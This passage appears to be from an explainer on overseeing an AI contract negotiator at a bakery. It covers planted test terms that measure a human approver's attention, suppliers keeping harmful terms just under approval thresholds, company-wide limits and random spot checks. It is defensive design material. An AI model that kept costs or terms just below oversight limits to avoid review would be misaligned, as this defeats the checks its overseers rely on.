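Software can plant harmful terms in approval requests to check a manager's attention during ordinary work, as well as to measure how fast the manager tires. Airport security software checks screeners' attention by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. The bakery's software would have to withhold the manager's answer about a planted term from the negotiator, so that the bakery never accepts the term or complains to the supplier about it.

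Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. A manager who caught 35 of 50 tests would have a catch rate of 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but 50 tests take almost a year at one a week.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance. The manager might then learn to recognise the tests instead of reading contracts more carefully. Varied tests based on real contracts would be harder to recognise.

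### Harmful terms just inside the limits

Every rule that reduces approval requests leaves some terms for the negotiator to accept alone, and a supplier can try to make its harmful terms qualify. If the negotiator accepts anything that costs less than €2,000, the supplier can ask for €1,900. Limiting the total cost of such terms prevents the supplier from repeating this many times, but it can still take any amount below the limit. With a limit of €5,000 per contract, fifty suppliers with one contract each could together take almost €250,000 without triggering an approval request.

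The bakery therefore needs a company-wide limit as well, set at a sum it can afford to lose. Keeping the limits secret helps only a little, because suppliers can work them out.

Random checks make it riskier for a supplier to stay just below the limit. Suppose that before signing the contract, the manager carefully reads one in ten of the terms the negotiator accepted alone, chosen at random. The manager has a 10% chance of reading any single harmful term. If the supplier slips in 20, the manager has an 88% chance of reading at least one, and the supplier can then expect a full review.

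Monetary limits also fail when the negotiator misjudges what a term could cost, as it might with the 48-hour limit on rejecting flour. A standard contract avoids this problem because the negotiator only has to notice that the wording has changed.
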